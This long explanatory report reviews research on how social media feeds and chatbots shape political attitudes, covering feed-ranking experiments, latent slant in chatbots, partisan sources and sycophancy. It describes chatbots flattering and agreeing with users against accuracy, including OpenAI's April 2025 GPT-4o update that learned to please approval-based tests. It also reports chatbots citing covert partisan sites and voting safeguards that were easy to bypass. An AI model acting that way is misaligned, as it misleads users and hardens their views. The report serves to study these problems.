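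The two groups' feelings moved by similar amounts, even though one group saw 91% fewer hostile posts and the other saw only 23% more. This could be chance, because the estimates are imprecise. Alternatively, the added posts may have been more effective because the researchers chose ones that agreed with the participant's politics.

Piccardi and colleagues also asked participants, inside the feed, about their emotions. Anger fell by about 5 points out of 100 when hostile posts became rarer and rose by about 5 when they became more common. Neither difference was detectable in the survey after the experiment. The researchers did not measure whether the change in feelings about the other party also faded in later weeks. They compare the thermometer result to about three years of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility, but a change measured the day after a week-long experiment may be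 far less durable than one that built up over years.

### Six months of alternative rankings

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such effects would hold over a longer period and on other platforms. The experiment included 9,386 people and ran between September 2024 and February 2025. A control group kept the platforms' own rankings, while an extension gave everyone else one of five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit at the same time.

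| Algorithm | What it did | Change in affective polarization (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | −0.015 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and lowered insults and moral outrage | −0.042* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with surprising ones, such as a conservative praising a Democrat | −0.020 |
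| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both parties' supporters | −0.011 |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets of varied politics | −0.044* |

Asterisks mark results that are statistically significant at the 5% level. Across all five algorithms, affective polarization fell by a significant 0.027 SD. The thermometer gap narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, but this figure on its own is not significant. Stray and colleagues measured ten main outcomes, and the overall fall in polarization would not remain significant after a strict correction for testing that many. The estimates for all five algorithms show a decrease, which is better evidence that the fall is real.

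The estimates suggest that about half of the fall in affective polarization came from people becoming slightly cooler towards their own party, and the rest from their becoming slightly warmer towards the other, so such a fall is not always good news. There was no significant effect on empathy with the other side, support for political violence or well-being. Nor was there a significant effect on knowledge of the news, even when news was added to people's feeds.

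Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 SD. The decline came mainly from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, which put posts from unfamiliar accounts into people's feeds. Add News reduced both polarization and user experience the most. The version that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones had a similar effect on polarization without a significant loss in user experience.

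Stray and colleagues report that daily use fell by 22 seconds on Facebook, from an average of about five and a half minutes, and by 12 seconds on Reddit, from about two minutes, but rose by 19 seconds on X, from about three minutes. They conclude that a platform would not necessarily lose business by reducing polarization. This depends on the algorithm, since Diverse Approval cut time on X by 30 seconds. The reported increase on X also seems to describe the two bridging algorithms better than the whole set of five. The figures for all five together are almost identical to those for the bridging algorithms alone, while a simple average of the five separate results for X gives a rise of only 8 seconds.

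Of the roughly 17,000 people who installed the extension, about 9,400 kept it for at least a week and 3,739 completed the final survey. Dropout rates were similar among people with changed and unchanged feeds, so dropout probably did not cause the effect, but those who remained may be unusually patient users. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, although people mostly use social media on their phones.

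Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, because politicians and publishers would have a reason to write more constructive posts. That is plausible, but Facebook had similar hopes for its "meaningful social interactions" ranking in 2018, and publishers found that posts that provoked arguments scored well. If a classifier rewards signs of compassion, people might likewise learn to imitate them.

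### Why the results differ

The experiments measured different attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues found that views on Ukraine and the Trump investigations changed but affective polarization did not, and they suggest that feelings about parties are too settled to shift in a few weeks. Piccardi and colleagues then shifted those feelings in one week. Shifting them may require a change to the feed aimed specifically at hostile content.

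A chronological feed is a poor test of that kind because it changes many things at once. On Facebook, it reduced uncivil posts, which might lower hostility, but increased political posts, which might raise it. The lack of an overall effect could be the result of two opposing effects cancelling out.

Limited precision may also explain some of the disagreement. With nearly 16,000 people in two equal groups, a simple comparison of averages has a margin of error of about 0.03 SD. An experiment of that size could easily miss an effect like the one Stray and colleagues found, so the two results do not contradict each other.

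### The case that feeds have little political effect

In a 2024 Nature review, *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues argue that public debate exaggerates the influence of social media. In their account, most people see little false or inflammatory content, the few who see a lot of it go looking for it, and algorithms are not mainly responsible for that exposure. They also reject the claim that social media is a primary cause of polarization.

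A 2026 study of Facebook and Instagram found that, across 231 million American Facebook accounts, untrustworthy sources supplied 1.1% of what the median user saw. For the most exposed 2.5% of users, they supplied about 60% of the political and social content from pages and groups. Removing these sources had no measurable effect even on heavy consumers, though the estimates for that group are less precise. The effects researchers do find are small. For example, six months of redesigned feeds on three platforms reduced affective polarization by less than a thirtieth of a standard deviation.

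One reply is that counting falsehoods misses most of the content that might matter. Meta's fact-checking partners had to flag a source twice before it counted as untrustworthy, and they could check only a small fraction of posts. In his UTS article, Rizoiu cites an estimate that unflagged misleading posts about COVID vaccines had 46 times the total impact of those fact-checkers flagged. Besides, much politically effective content is not false. The hostile posts that Piccardi and colleagues studied made up about a tenth of their participants' feeds, and an activist can change a reader's priorities with accurate stories about crime.

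Studies in which people quit a platform offer another way to test whether an algorithm keeps influencing people through the accounts they follow, since quitting removes those accounts too. Gauthier and colleagues cite one in which quitting Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarization. In another, people who quit during the 2020 election reported somewhat less support for Trump, but the effect did not meet the researchers' own threshold for significance. These results are consistent with lasting influence through followed accounts, but they fit equally well with the simpler idea that social media affects politics however a platform orders its posts.

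The experiments support the view that social media feeds modestly influence political attitudes. The evidence is most convincing where researchers changed specific content and attitudes moved as predicted. Only one study, conducted on X, supports the claim that an algorithm's effects persist after people switch it off. Repeating that study on Facebook would be difficult because most users have already spent years with its algorithm.

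## Political slant in chatbots that nobody asked to persuade

Unlike a social media feed, which selects posts, a chatbot writes the text itself, so it can favour one side through its choice of arguments, words or sources. *Latent slant* is a political lean in a model's answers that comes from its data and training, without any instruction to persuade. Most tests of American chatbots find a lean to the left, but the size of the lean and the ranking of the products vary greatly from test to test.

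### How slant gets into a model

Developers build a chatbot in stages, and each stage can introduce slant. First, a language model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. Some countries, professions and political groups write far more of that text than others, and the model learns their ways of describing the world along with their facts. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* offers this as a likely reason that even Grok, which Elon Musk promotes as an alternative to "woke" chatbots, gives many left-leaning answers. Its developer, xAI, may have trained it on the same data that rival companies used, or even on the output of their chatbots.

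Next come preference ratings. People, or another model standing in for them, compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, and training makes the preferred kind of answer more common. Raters need not be thinking about politics for their tastes to matter, and training can enlarge a slight tilt. In the usual mathematical treatment, if a share p of raters prefers answer A to answer B, A earns a reward that is higher by

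r = ln(p / (1 − p))

Training then multiplies the odds of the model giving answer A by e^(r/τ), where τ (tau) represents how firmly the developer holds the model to its earlier behaviour. The ratings change the model more when τ is small.

Suppose 55% of raters prefer the left-leaning version of two otherwise equal answers, so that r is 0.20, and the untrained model gives each version half the time. If τ is 1, the trained model gives the left-leaning version 55% of the time, which matches the raters. If τ is 0.1, it does so about 88% of the time. A small tilt among raters could therefore be enough to produce a much larger one in the model, though real training is messier and the example does not show that raters have such a tilt.

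The researcher David Rozado deliberately tuned a model toward a chosen part of the political spectrum, and reports that this took only modest computing power and a small amount of custom training data (quoted in Mind Matters, 2024). His result shows how easily slant can arise, but not how often it arises by accident.

Finally, companies write system instructions, hidden text that precedes every conversation and sets the chatbot's tone and limits. Outsiders usually cannot tell whether a chatbot's behavior comes from these instructions or from a change in training. When The Washington Post tested Grok in June 2026, the chatbot gave only right-leaning arguments on trans rights, in line with Musk's public position. The Decoder suspects that someone intervened on that topic. If so, the answer reflects that intervention rather than a latent slant. A company that tries to correct a slant may also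 distort the answers in a new way.

### Slant from the sources a chatbot finds

Many chatbots now search the web before they answer, so an even-handed model can still produce a one-sided answer if the pages it finds lean one way. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) describes an experiment on fact-checking in which researchers slanted a chatbot built on GPT-5.1 without retraining the model. They sorted news sites into left and right for its searches and changed its instructions to slant the wording.

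The same thing can happen without the developer's knowledge. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) excerpts a September 2026 Politico article in which two analysts at NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, describe a test of seven chatbots. The analysts asked them about candidates and issues recently covered by 12 "pink slime" sites, six left-leaning and six right-leaning. These sites look like independent local newspapers, but groups with political aims fund them without telling readers. The chatbots cited at least one such site in 48.2% of 168 answers, and only one answer mentioned that the source was partisan.

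ChatGPT cited the sites most often, in 17 of its 24 answers (70.8%), and Grok least often, in 7 of 24 (29.2%). Claude cited them in 12 answers (50%) and Gemini in 10 (41.7%), but with only 24 answers from each chatbot, that difference is too small to rank the two.

Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. The analysts think this may be due more to how often the sites publish than to any bias in the chatbots, because the progressive sites post far more. If they are right, a chatbot that treats every site alike will still lean towards whichever side publishes more.

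The 48.2% figure does not describe ordinary use, because NewsGuard took its questions from the partisan sites' own coverage. NewsGuard also sells reliability labels for news sources, as Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) points out, so it gains when people worry about sources. Microsoft replied that its chatbot, Copilot, draws on high-quality search results and encourages users to check them, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN's *AI成政治宣傳新管道「粉紅肉渣」網站漸增*. The other six companies did not comment. NewsGuard counted 1,179 pink slime sites, compared with 937 surviving American daily newspapers, according to the same article.

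Reporters at the US broadcaster NPR put 37 questions about ten congressional races to ChatGPT and Gemini for *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026). An unknown operator had set up a network of 37 websites, mostly promoting Democrats, and ten of the sites posed as local newspapers. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 answers, 17 of which cited a fake newspaper. One of these newspapers, the *Kalamazoo Beacon*, had published 16 stories, all about the same Democrat. When asked who cared about affordability, ChatGPT put that candidate at the top of its answer and cited the *Beacon*.

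Gemini did not cite the network at all, although it had cited pink slime sites in ten of its 24 answers to NewsGuard. A product can therefore do well in one test and badly in another. NPR also asked each question only once, and chatbots often give a different answer when asked the same question again.

ChatGPT relied on the network most for questions about minor offices. When NPR asked about five Michigan city council candidates whom one of the sites had covered, ChatGPT cited that site every time. Researchers call a subject with little credible coverage a "data void", and local elections have many of them. News organizations may be unintentionally making the problem worse. Many block AI companies' software from reading their pages because it takes their work and brings in no revenue. The partisan network explicitly allowed that software and wrote many articles as questions and answers, a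 format that chatbots tend to cite.

The network's operator presumably wanted this result, even if OpenAI did not. But an AI system's sources can also be one-sided without anyone trying to mislead it. Campaigns & Elections' *The ‘Do My Own Research’ Voter Has a New Research Assistant* describes a test during the 2025 race for governor of New Jersey. When asked what the Republican, Jack Ciattarelli, would do about healthcare, Google's AI cited nothing from his own website. Its sources included a trade union federation and Planned Parenthood, both of which had endorsed his opponent. Ciattarelli had published his policies, but in a format that AI systems do not easily read. The article describes a single answer and is by a consultant who judges how well campaigns perform in AI search.

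The wording of a question can also affect which sources a chatbot uses. Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), a nonprofit that studies democracy, is testing seven chatbots and search tools with voters' questions. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) reports that when a question repeated an opponent's attack on a candidate, the chatbots generally turned to less trustworthy sources. A voter checking an accusation may therefore get worse sources than one asking about policy.

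### Questionnaires

The oldest way to measure slant is to give a chatbot a political questionnaire made for people. The Political Compass Test has 62 statements and scores the respondent from left to right and from authoritarian to libertarian. Other researchers use opinion polls, so that they can compare the chatbot's answers with those of real voters. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) ran both kinds of test on six models, including 1,540 Pew Research Center survey questions. It measured how far each model's answers were from those of Democrats and of Republicans, using the *Wasserstein distance*. This is roughly the share of answers that would have to move along the scale to make one set match the other, multiplied by how far they would have to move.

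Questionnaires are easy to run and repeat, but people rarely use chatbots to answer them. Small changes in wording or in the order of the options can change a model's answers. Rozado (2025) adds in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* that the tests have their own biases, since someone had to decide which statements count as left and where the centre lies. The model may also tailor its answers to the kind of person it infers is asking, in which case the score partly reflects its guess about the researcher.

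### Open answers rated for balance

In June 2026, The Washington Post instead asked six models political questions designed by researchers, let them write short answers, and checked which side's arguments each answer contained. Business Today gives the full breakdown for four of the models.

| Model | Only left-leaning arguments | Both sides | Only right-leaning arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 (ChatGPT) | 80% | 17% | 3% |
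| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| xAI Grok 4.3 | 40% | 27% | 33% |
| Google Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 93% | 0% |

The other two were DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, and Arya, from the right-wing social network Gab. DeepSeek gave only left-leaning arguments in 70% of its answers, and Arya did so in 50%. Gab says it built Arya on "conservative principles", but Arya gave only left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as it gave only right-leaning ones.

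GPT-5.5's only purely right-leaning answer made up 3% of its total, which implies about 30 questions per model. The gap between ChatGPT and Gemini is far too large to be due to chance, even with so few questions. But Grok would then have given about 12 left-leaning answers and 10 right-leaning ones, so the claim that it leans left overall rests on a difference of two answers. Grok was also more one-sided than Claude, since it argued for a single side in almost three quarters of its answers. Subtracting right-leaning answers from left-leaning ones would hide this and make Grok look more balanced than Claude.

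The Post limited answers to 30 words, according to AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*. That leaves little room for a second side, so the test may overstate how one-sided the models are at normal length. However, the limit cannot explain the differences between models, because Gemini presented both sides within it.

Some ratings of open-ended answers combine slant with other faults. Forum AI, which evaluates chatbots on news, found that 90% of four chatbots' answers about elections failed on "accuracy, bias, or source selection", according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Nearly 36% contained a factual error. An answer could fail for a wrong date or a poor citation without favouring anyone, so the 90% figure is weak evidence of slant.

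### Tone towards politicians

A third method avoids asking models for political opinions. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024, since published in *npj Artificial Intelligence*), Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages. They first used a plain request such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden." They then gave the description to the same model in a new conversation and asked it to rate the writer's likely opinion of Snowden, from "very negative" to "very positive".

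The researchers turned these ratings into numbers from 0 to 1. They also used 61 tags to label the causes each politician supported or opposed, and averaged the ratings for each tag. If a model describes supporters of environmental protection more warmly than other models do, for example, it leans toward that cause relative to them.

The models differed most on a scale from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, which accounted for 54.7% of the variation. Models answering in English, French or Spanish were nearer the progressive end than models answering in Arabic, Chinese or Russian. The developer's home region also mattered. American models answering in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while Chinese models answering in Chinese were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Among American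 models, Gemini favoured progressive values and Grok leaned towards conservative nationalism, according to Dolan (2026), in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*.

The study's evidence does not fully support its title. Models from different countries also tend to differ in the languages of their training text, the laws their developers must obey and the customers those developers hope to attract, and the study cannot separate these influences from the creators' own views. The same model answers differently in Chinese and in English, which suggests that training text has some influence, since the developer is the same in both cases. Each model also rated its own descriptions, so a difference between two models could come from the descriptions or from how each model rates them.

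### Why the methods disagree

The results for Gemini are hard to reconcile. It was by far the most balanced model in the Post's test, but Buyl and colleagues placed it near the progressive extreme. *Language-Dependent Political Bias in AI* (2025) gave the Political Compass Test to ChatGPT and Gemini in 14 languages and found Gemini further left on average.

Part of the explanation may be that Google changed the model, since Buyl and colleagues tested an experimental version from 2024, long before Gemini 3.1 Pro. The methods also measure different things. A model can describe environmental campaigners warmly and still set out both sides of a carbon tax when asked about one. It can also pick the left-leaning option when a questionnaire forces a choice, then give both views when it can write freely. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) makes this point in its subtitle, calling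 political bias "instrument-dependent".

The scales also have different zero points. Buyl and colleagues subtracted the average across models or languages before comparing them, so their results show which ones are further left than others, but not whether the whole group is to the left of the public. The Post counted arguments and used an even mix of left and right as its zero point. Grok can therefore be more conservative than other American models and still give slightly more left-leaning answers than right-leaning ones.

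Other researchers avoid choosing political questions themselves. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* compares the language of AI systems with that of Republican and Democratic members of Congress, then combines the result with three other measures in a single index. Justin Grimmer, Andrew Hall and Sean Westwood had users judge the slant of the answers. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes this approach as a response to the artificiality of quizzes. Users perceived a leftward slant in many models and preferred more neutral answers, according to *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025). Four methods with different weaknesses all show a leftward lean on American politics, so the lean is unlikely to be purely an artefact of one test. They are much weaker evidence for any particular estimate of its size.

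### The version researchers test and the version people use

Most audits send questions through an *application programming interface* (API), a connection for software, rather than the chatbot's website or app, because it is cheaper and makes thousands of questions practical. The company may use different instructions and filters in the consumer product. The Post used APIs without any personalization, so its results describe the models behind ChatGPT and Gemini more directly than the products.

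In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) measured how much a chatbot's behaviour can differ between the API and the website. They held 56 conversations of 20 turns each with two ChatGPT models, half through the API and half on the website, with another model playing a user who had conspiratorial or delusional ideas. Human graders counted good behaviour, such as disagreeing with the user, and bad behaviour, such as flattery. GPT-4o behaved badly almost twice as much through the API as on the website. For GPT-5 the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction, so no simple correction can turn API results into website results.

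The test date mattered even more. Through the API, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much bad behaviour as good in August 2025, and roughly the reverse by October. The August figures came from an earlier project, but Kirgis and colleagues compared the same 14 opening prompts and used the same automated grader.

They did not test political slant, which may vary less between versions than flattery does. Still, companies now use the same argument against election audits. When IFPG found that Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to a third of questions about how to vote, Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active, because part of the research used an API. IFPG responded that it had compared the API with the website and found similar results, but it has not published that comparison. Anthropic's reply shows only that the safeguards might have affected the results.

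### From slanted answers to changed minds

These audits examined only what chatbots write and did not test whether readers' opinions changed, whereas the experiments on social media feeds measured people's attitudes. To affect politics, a slanted answer has to reach someone who does not already agree with it and lastingly change that person's view.

One limit on how far slanted chatbots can shift public opinion is how many people use them for information. According to a 2026 Pew survey cited by NPR, about half of American adults use chatbots, and 42% of those users search for information with them. That is about 21% of adults, and presumably fewer ask about politics. If all 21% moved by 0.1 standard deviations in the same direction and nobody else moved, support for a measure in an evenly split population of 10 million would rise by about 84,000 people, compared with about 400,000 if everyone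 moved. The 0.1 is an assumption close to the effect of X's algorithm on policy opinions, not an estimate for chatbots.

The survey may understate exposure, because people also read AI answers they did not ask for. Campaigns & Elections cites another Pew finding that 79% of Americans under 30 see AI summaries at least occasionally when they search. About half find the summaries somewhat trustworthy.

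Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers on the 19-model study, told Dolan that the effects may be relatively small in isolation but substantial given how many people are likely to use these systems. These effects add up if popular chatbots all lean the same way. If they lean in different directions and people choose the one that shares their views, the two sides may move further apart while average opinion hardly changes.

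A chatbot could also affect a vote without changing the voter's opinions. NPR posed as three New York voters, one liberal, one conservative and one independent, and asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first. When NPR added that the voter was in a hurry, every chatbot except Gemini gave the liberal and conservative voters lists of candidates matching their stated views. Because the lists matched each voter's own side, this is not latent slant. But a voter who follows such a list lets the chatbot judge which candidates fit their views, so an error or a skewed source would carry over into their vote. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* had earlier found that such safeguards were generally easy to get around, with Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4 the two exceptions, though Claude did provide lists in NPR's test.

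### The dispute over neutrality

Measuring slant requires some idea of what an unslanted answer would be. President Trump has signed an executive order demanding neutral AI tools, as Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* notes, and AI companies say they want their products to be balanced. But De Bie told Dolan that neutrality "cannot even be defined, let alone achieved", because even a chatbot that presents several viewpoints must choose which to emphasize.

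Standards for judging slant can conflict, as the Post's questions show. One standard is equal space for both sides. When the Post asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory, only Gemini offered an argument in favour, that conquest could strengthen the economy. This met the standard, but many people would think worse of the answer for it. Another possible standard is public opinion. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek both argued against the death penalty, which most Americans have supported for decades, so by that standard they were slanted. No country in the European Union has the death penalty, and the same answer would seem ordinary in much of Europe. The Decoder argues that sorting answers into left and right may be too simple. It says the right-leaning position on some of the topics conflicts with scientific consensus or human rights, and that asking a chatbot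 to argue for it would mean treating facts or basic rights as matters of opinion.

Hall suggests that companies could measure how slanted users find their models' answers and adjust the models accordingly, which might make people trust them more. Researchers would then not have to decide where the political centre is. But perceived neutrality is a proxy objective. A company that trained for it could end up with answers that nobody objects to, even on questions where one side is wrong, and would still have to decide whose perceptions count.

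De Bie and his colleagues prefer a variety of political slants among chatbots to enforced neutrality. They compare chatbots with newspapers, which democracies allow to have opinions, and propose rules against monopolies so that no single slant dominates. But the comparison depends on people knowing which way their chatbot leans, as readers of a partisan newspaper usually do.

Some chatbot errors are faults under any definition of neutrality. In one exchange that NPR saw, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan election that were later than the real ones, which could prevent a voter of either party from voting. A chatbot that cites a campaign's website as if it were a local newspaper misinforms the reader about the source, even if the article is accurate. Companies could correct both errors without deciding where the political centre lies.

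## Chatbots that agree with and adapt to the user

A latent slant pushes all of a chatbot's users in the same direction, but a chatbot can also shift towards each user's own views. *Sycophancy* is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its answers less accurate. *Personalization* means changing what a system shows or says based on information about the user, such as details stored from earlier conversations. Both could harden people's existing opinions on every side without changing the average opinion. There is good evidence that chatbots flatter their users, but much weaker evidence that ordinary chatbots make users' politics more extreme.

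### How training on approval produces agreement

*Large Language Models are Echo Chambers* (Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues, 2024) tested five early chatbots on 333 opinions adapted from tweets about climate change, abortion, feminism and atheism. On average, the chatbots agreed about three times as often as they disagreed. Some of this agreement may imitate human conversation, in which people often agree out of politeness. Training on users' approval can add to it.

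Chatbots can learn to agree with users from people's ratings of answers, because people tend to rate agreement highly. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that participants rated replies that endorsed their behaviour 9 to 15% higher in quality than replies that disapproved of it. The developer uses such ratings to train a *reward model*, software that predicts how highly a person would rate an answer. If raters liked agreement, the reward model predicts higher ratings for answers that agree, whether or not they are accurate. The developer then tunes the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, so the chatbot agrees more often, even in conversations that no person rated.

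Unlike a latent slant produced by ratings, this can happen even if the raters as a group don't lean to one side. Suppose half of a chatbot's users are on the left and half on the right, and each prefers an answer from their own side 60% of the time. If the chatbot gives everyone the left-leaning answer, that answer wins 60% of comparisons among users on the left and 40% among users on the right, or half overall. If it gives each user the answer from their own side, it wins 60% overall. Under the formula for preference training given earlier, with τ at 0.1, a model that initially matched the user half the time would end up doing so about 98% of the time. But it can match users only if it has some clue to their politics, such as the wording of a question or a stored memory.

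### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In practice, developers combine user approval with other rewards, and a model's behaviour depends on the balance between them. OpenAI upset that balance in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

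OpenAI's reward signals reflect, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

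An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and approval has 20%, the frank answer scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.66. If the weights shift to 60% and 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68, even though the main signal still counts for more than approval.

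Before the release, OpenAI ran its standard tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which gave the update to a small number of users and compared it with the old version, and those users seemed to like it. The A/B test relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. These measured much the same kind of approval that the update had rewarded, so a model that had learned to please people was likely to pass.

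Some of OpenAI's expert testers had noticed that the model "felt" slightly off, and several were worried about its tone and style. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, and the company had no pre-release test for it. OpenAI gave the positive numbers more weight than the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended, so late that night the company changed the system instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

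In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction more weight. In a fuller account on 2 May, it promised to test for sycophancy and said that problems with a model's behaviour could now block a release even when A/B tests looked good. These later commitments probably matter more, because long-term satisfaction is still a form of approval and people may remain satisfied with a chatbot that misleads them.

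Both explanations come from OpenAI, the company responsible. It called its diagnosis an "early assessment" and gave no figures for how much each change had contributed. The harm was partly anticipated. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and other teams were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work had not yet become part of the release process.

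### Experiments on confidence and extremity

Sycophancy persisted after that update and occurs in models from several companies. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and report that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This figure seems to be an average of percentage-point gaps. On ordinary requests for advice, for instance, people endorsed the action 39% of the time and the models' rate was 48 points higher. The models also sided with the user in 51% of disputes in which members of a Reddit forum had judged the user to be wrong.

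Cheng and colleagues had 800 Americans discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. The chatbot endorsed what half of them had done and disapproved of what the others had done. The people it endorsed ended up 1.03 points more convinced that they were in the right, on a seven-point scale, and 0.49 points less willing to make amends than the others. The effects were larger in two further experiments, in which 1,605 people read replies about imaginary disputes. Telling readers that a reply came from an AI lowered their trust in it but did not reduce its influence.

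The experiments had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so they cannot show how much of the gap came from flattery and how much from criticism. They were also about personal quarrels, and people may hold political opinions more firmly than opinions about those.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on chatbots and politics with 3,285 people. In the first, which Hedrih (2026) describes in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. Three groups discussed gun control: one with a version instructed to validate their views, one with a version instructed to challenge them, and one with a version that had no special instructions. A control group talked about cats and dogs.

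*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the validating chatbot made users' attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised their certainty by 4.04 points, while the challenging one made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, GPT-4o without instructions did not significantly increase extremity. The validation result therefore shows what a more sycophantic product could do, but it is poor evidence about the ordinary product.

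In the third experiment, some chatbots supplied facts and others only validated or challenged the user. Participants who got facts from a validating chatbot ended up more extreme than those who got facts from a challenging one. When the chatbots supplied no facts, this difference did not appear. Flattery made the conversations more enjoyable, but the selection of facts seems to have moved opinions. Participants also tended to regard the validating chatbot as unbiased, so they had little reason to discount what it told them. As of January 2026, the work had not been peer reviewed.

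Batista and Griffiths explain in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) why selected facts can mislead even someone who reasons well. For example, a player in a game might have to discover a hidden rule about sets of three numbers. The true rule is "any rising numbers", but the player suspects "rising by two" and asks a chatbot for examples. The chatbot gives 4, 6, 8 and then 10, 12, 14. Both sets follow the true rule, but the chatbot chose them because they fit the player's guess.

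When 100 sets of numbers satisfy the true rule and only 10 of those satisfy the guess, a set that fits both is ten times as likely to turn up if the guess is right. By Bayes' rule, a player who began at even odds should be 91% confident in the guess after one example and 99% after two. The player applies Bayes' rule correctly to true information but becomes almost certain of something false, because they mistakenly treat the examples as a fair sample.

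Batista and Griffiths gave 105 people an ordinary GPT model as their assistant, and the participants' confidence rose by an average of 5.4 points over three rounds (0.24 SD). This compares participants with their own starting point, so practice may explain some of the increase. Still, a chatbot might make people surer of an opinion without making the opinion more extreme.

### ChatGPT's memory and the 2026 midterms

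Researchers wrote the instructions for many of these chatbots, and participants usually had no history with them. A team at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) instead studied what ChatGPT produced in people's own accounts. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (CITP Blog, 2026) describes how the team recruited 160 users in five states with competitive Senate races during the last days before the midterm elections. A browser extension entered the same questions in each account, covering candidates' positions, the administration's record, local election news and how to vote.

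The extension asked each question twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off, to show how much the answers varied when the memory setting stayed the same. Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) and were not told whether memory had been on. The team repeated the study with 167 users a week after the election and reported it in CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you* (2026).

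| Result | Before the election | After the election |
|---|---|---|
| Difference that memory made to slant, beyond ordinary variation | 0.12 SD (p < 0.001) | 0.16 SD (p < 0.001) |
| Shift towards the user's own party | 0.10 SD (p < 0.05) | 0.08 SD (p = 0.07) |
| Voting-advice answers that named a candidate | 2 of 576 | 34 of 616 |

Before the election, turning memory on moved ChatGPT's answers towards the user's own party, for both Democrats and Republicans. The researchers found no substantial difference in tone or sources, so the shift seems to come from what the answers emphasized. ChatGPT almost never recommended a candidate outright, though it did so more often after the election, when the question became whom the user *should have* voted for. Most of those answers favoured Democrats, and personalization made no substantial difference.

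The shift towards the user's party was not statistically significant in the second round, but it was almost the same size as in the first, so the two rounds agree more closely than their p-values suggest. CITP says both sets of results are preliminary and may change.

A shift of 0.10 SD is a little less than a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale, so memory would move the answers that a typical Democrat and a typical Republican receive about a sixth of a point further apart. Few readers could notice that difference, and nobody has shown that it changes their views.

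The audit may understate how far ChatGPT adapts to its users. Even with memory off, a model can often see a user's full name and approximate location. Everyone in the audit also asked questions written by political scientists, whereas a real user may reveal a good deal through the way a question is worded. But more personalization does not necessarily mean more agreement on every subject. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) tested nine models and found that personalization made them more emotionally attuned to the user, while its effect on their independence of judgement depended on the role they were playing.

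### Delusions and groups around chatbot personas

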